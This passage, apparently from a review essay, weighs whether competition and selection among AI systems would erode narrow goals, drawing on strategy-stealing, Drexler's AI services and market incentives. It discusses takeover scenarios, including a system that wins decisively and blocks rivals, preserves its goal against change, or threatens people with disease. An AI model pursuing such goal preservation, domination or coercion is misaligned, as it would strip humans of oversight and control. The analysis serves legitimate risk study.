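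Rejecting useful changes could be a larger disadvantage. In a trained network, knowledge and motives may be so mixed together that many improvements in ability would also alter the goal. A paperclip maximiser with a strong reason to preserve its goal would have to do without those improvements, though nobody has measured how many there would be.

The essay also uses human beings as evidence. Evolution gave people crude drives for status and exploration, which led to monasteries, pure mathematics and rockets. This suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. But it is poor evidence that selection favours the change, because the essay's own examples include birth control, where reflection has led people away from what selection rewards by letting them have fewer descendants.

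Even if the essay is right, the winner could still be a non-reflective optimiser, because more intelligence is also a narrow objective and a system could pursue it without considering whether it was worth having. The essay doesn't claim that such a system would be good for people, and a machine that turned the Earth into computers would be no better for us than one that turned it into paperclips.

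The essay also concedes that a brittle optimiser with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money could cause enormous damage, and that such systems probably pose most of the near-term danger. Selection over hundreds of generations gives no protection against them, because a system could disable a hospital network in a few hours.

Some of the essay's claims are testable. The essay says its view would lose support if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets while their concepts changed, or if, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beat agents that optimised for intelligence. Researchers could run small versions of both tests now, though a result from a simulated economy might not carry over to a real one.

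### Ants and fire ants

One reader of the essay replied that ants are very successful without being very intelligent. The reader suggested that small programs that copied themselves using almost no resources, and took useful tricks from their rivals, might beat a few brilliant systems by being fast, numerous and varied. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe. If they were, he thought, we could change their environment "on a whim" so drastically that they couldn't adapt.

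Simple copiers are hard to remove if they depend on the same things as their more intelligent rivals. From 1957 the American government spent years and a great deal of money trying to eradicate the imported fire ant from the southern states with insecticides, and the ants kept spreading. Making the land uninhabitable would no doubt kill them all, but people live there too. The Slammer worm similarly depended on the networks that everyone else was using.

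Still, fire ants have not taken control away from people. Selection rarely leaves only one kind of winner, and bacteria, ants and people all thrive at the same time. So the comparison supports the idea that unreflective copiers could be numerous and do a lot of harm, but not that they would end up in control.

Ants also show that simple individuals can do complicated things together. A worker ant usually helps her relatives reproduce instead of having offspring of her own. Copies of one AI system would be more alike than sister ants, so each might sacrifice itself even more readily for the group's aims. The group could plan and adapt well even if no single copy could, and no copy would have to consider whether the aims were worthwhile.

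### If one system wins first

Selection can remove a petty goal only while there are competitors. The essay calls this the crux, because a system with a foolish goal would need to gain a decisive lead only once if it could then prevent any rival from appearing.

The essay replies that staying in control also takes great intelligence, because the winner has to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. These tasks do take great intelligence, but they require skill in choosing means and give the system no reason to change its end. Without rivals, the system can also be somewhat inefficient and still stay in control.

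A digital system could protect its goal from accidental change by keeping several copies and comparing them. If each of five copies independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of storing a given bit wrongly, the chance that a majority were wrong would be about 1 in 100 million. This would work best for a goal written in a file, and less well for a trained network, whose goal might shift when the system learned something new or retrained itself.

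An early victory could also protect what people value. Bostrom's singleton would end the competition to stop selection from eroding those values. If one system or authority wins within a few months, its goal will depend mostly on how developers trained it and who controlled it, because selection will not have had time to produce the effects either side predicts.

### Does a reflective system have to lose?

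A system that cares about other things can still compete if it is patient. Christiano makes this point with an idea from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then copy it. The extra move never hurts, and they can't both win. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence over the distant future, people with similar resources and an equally good AI could do too, and decide later how to use the influence. If people start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should then expect to end up with about 99 per cent.

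Carl Shulman, who helped to develop the race model with a single safety decision, has made a similar argument about colonising space. He imagines one civilisation that wants to create happy lives and another that only wants to spread. Both send out self-copying probes, but the first adds an instruction to start creating good lives once there is nowhere left to spread. The probes carry so much information that the extra instruction might slow them by one part in a trillion. By the time the rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light years, the first civilisation's would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can travel, so the gap could not grow large enough to matter.

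Systems that spend resources on other things along the way are at a greater disadvantage, but selection against them may still be slow. Suppose reflective systems start with 99 per cent of all resources and grow by 9 per cent a year because of this spending, while their rivals grow by 10 per cent. The rivals catch up after about 503 years. By then both groups would have grown more than a billion billion times, so they would probably have run out of room long before.

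These arguments fail if people can't copy the strategy. A machine that doesn't need clean air or food could threaten to release a disease, but people couldn't make the same threat without endangering themselves. People would also need an AI that was as capable as its rival and that they could trust, and making it trustworthy might slow them down. People are also often impatient, and may spend their resources now or hand them to a system that turns out to be a bad choice.

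Waiting also raises a moral problem. A reflective system that behaves exactly like a ruthless one until the competition ends does the same damage in the meantime, and the people who live through that period gain nothing from its better intentions. If it must keep defending itself for ever, or if it changes while it waits, those intentions may never benefit anyone.

### What buyers choose

For now, most selection among AI systems happens in a market. Buyers generally want a system that does what they meant and stops when they tell it to. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that buyers want services, and that a service doesn't need an agent with broad goals of its own. A translation system could become superhumanly good at its work without trying to achieve anything else. Developing new services can itself be a service, so companies could automate even AI research with many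 specialised systems that people direct. Drexler concludes that general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value" by comparison. He also thinks competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, since asking a person for advice is often easy and useful.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Cruise was one of Waymo's main competitors until 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise lost its permit to operate there without drivers, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo, which had a better reputation for safety, kept growing. It took one serious accident, not a catastrophe, for the market and the regulator to punish the less careful company.

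Bounded AI services do not reflect. A translation system that never considers whether translation is worthwhile is as unreflective as a chess engine, and both are harmless largely because their tasks are limited. Buyers may prefer such systems, because few people want software that questions their plans. The market could therefore favour systems that do not reflect while selecting against dangerous ones, as long as someone can still limit what the systems do and switch them off.

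Companies now sell general agents that work for hours with little supervision, as well as narrow services. Drexler's account allows for this, since an agent can provide a service too, but these agents make his claim about value look too strong. An agent that carries on through every obstacle saves its user time, whereas one that keeps stopping to ask permission can be nearly as much trouble as doing the work without it.

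Buyers also choose by what they can measure. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and persuading someone with helping her find out what is true. The first goal in each pair is easier to measure and to optimise, and he expects AI to widen that gap. Drexler himself warns of seductive and addictive applications, and says that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Similarly, people have bred dogs to be much more obedient than wolves, but they have also bred bulldogs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, because buyers liked how they looked.

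A buyer has even less reason to choose a cautious system when other people bear the harm. Suppose a cautious agent completes 80 jobs out of 100, each worth 10 to the buyer, while a persistent agent completes 90 but does 200 worth of damage to a stranger. The buyer gets 800 from the cautious agent and 900 from the persistent one, so he chooses the persistent one, even though its total benefit after the damage is only 700. If the law made him pay for the damage, he would choose the cautious agent.
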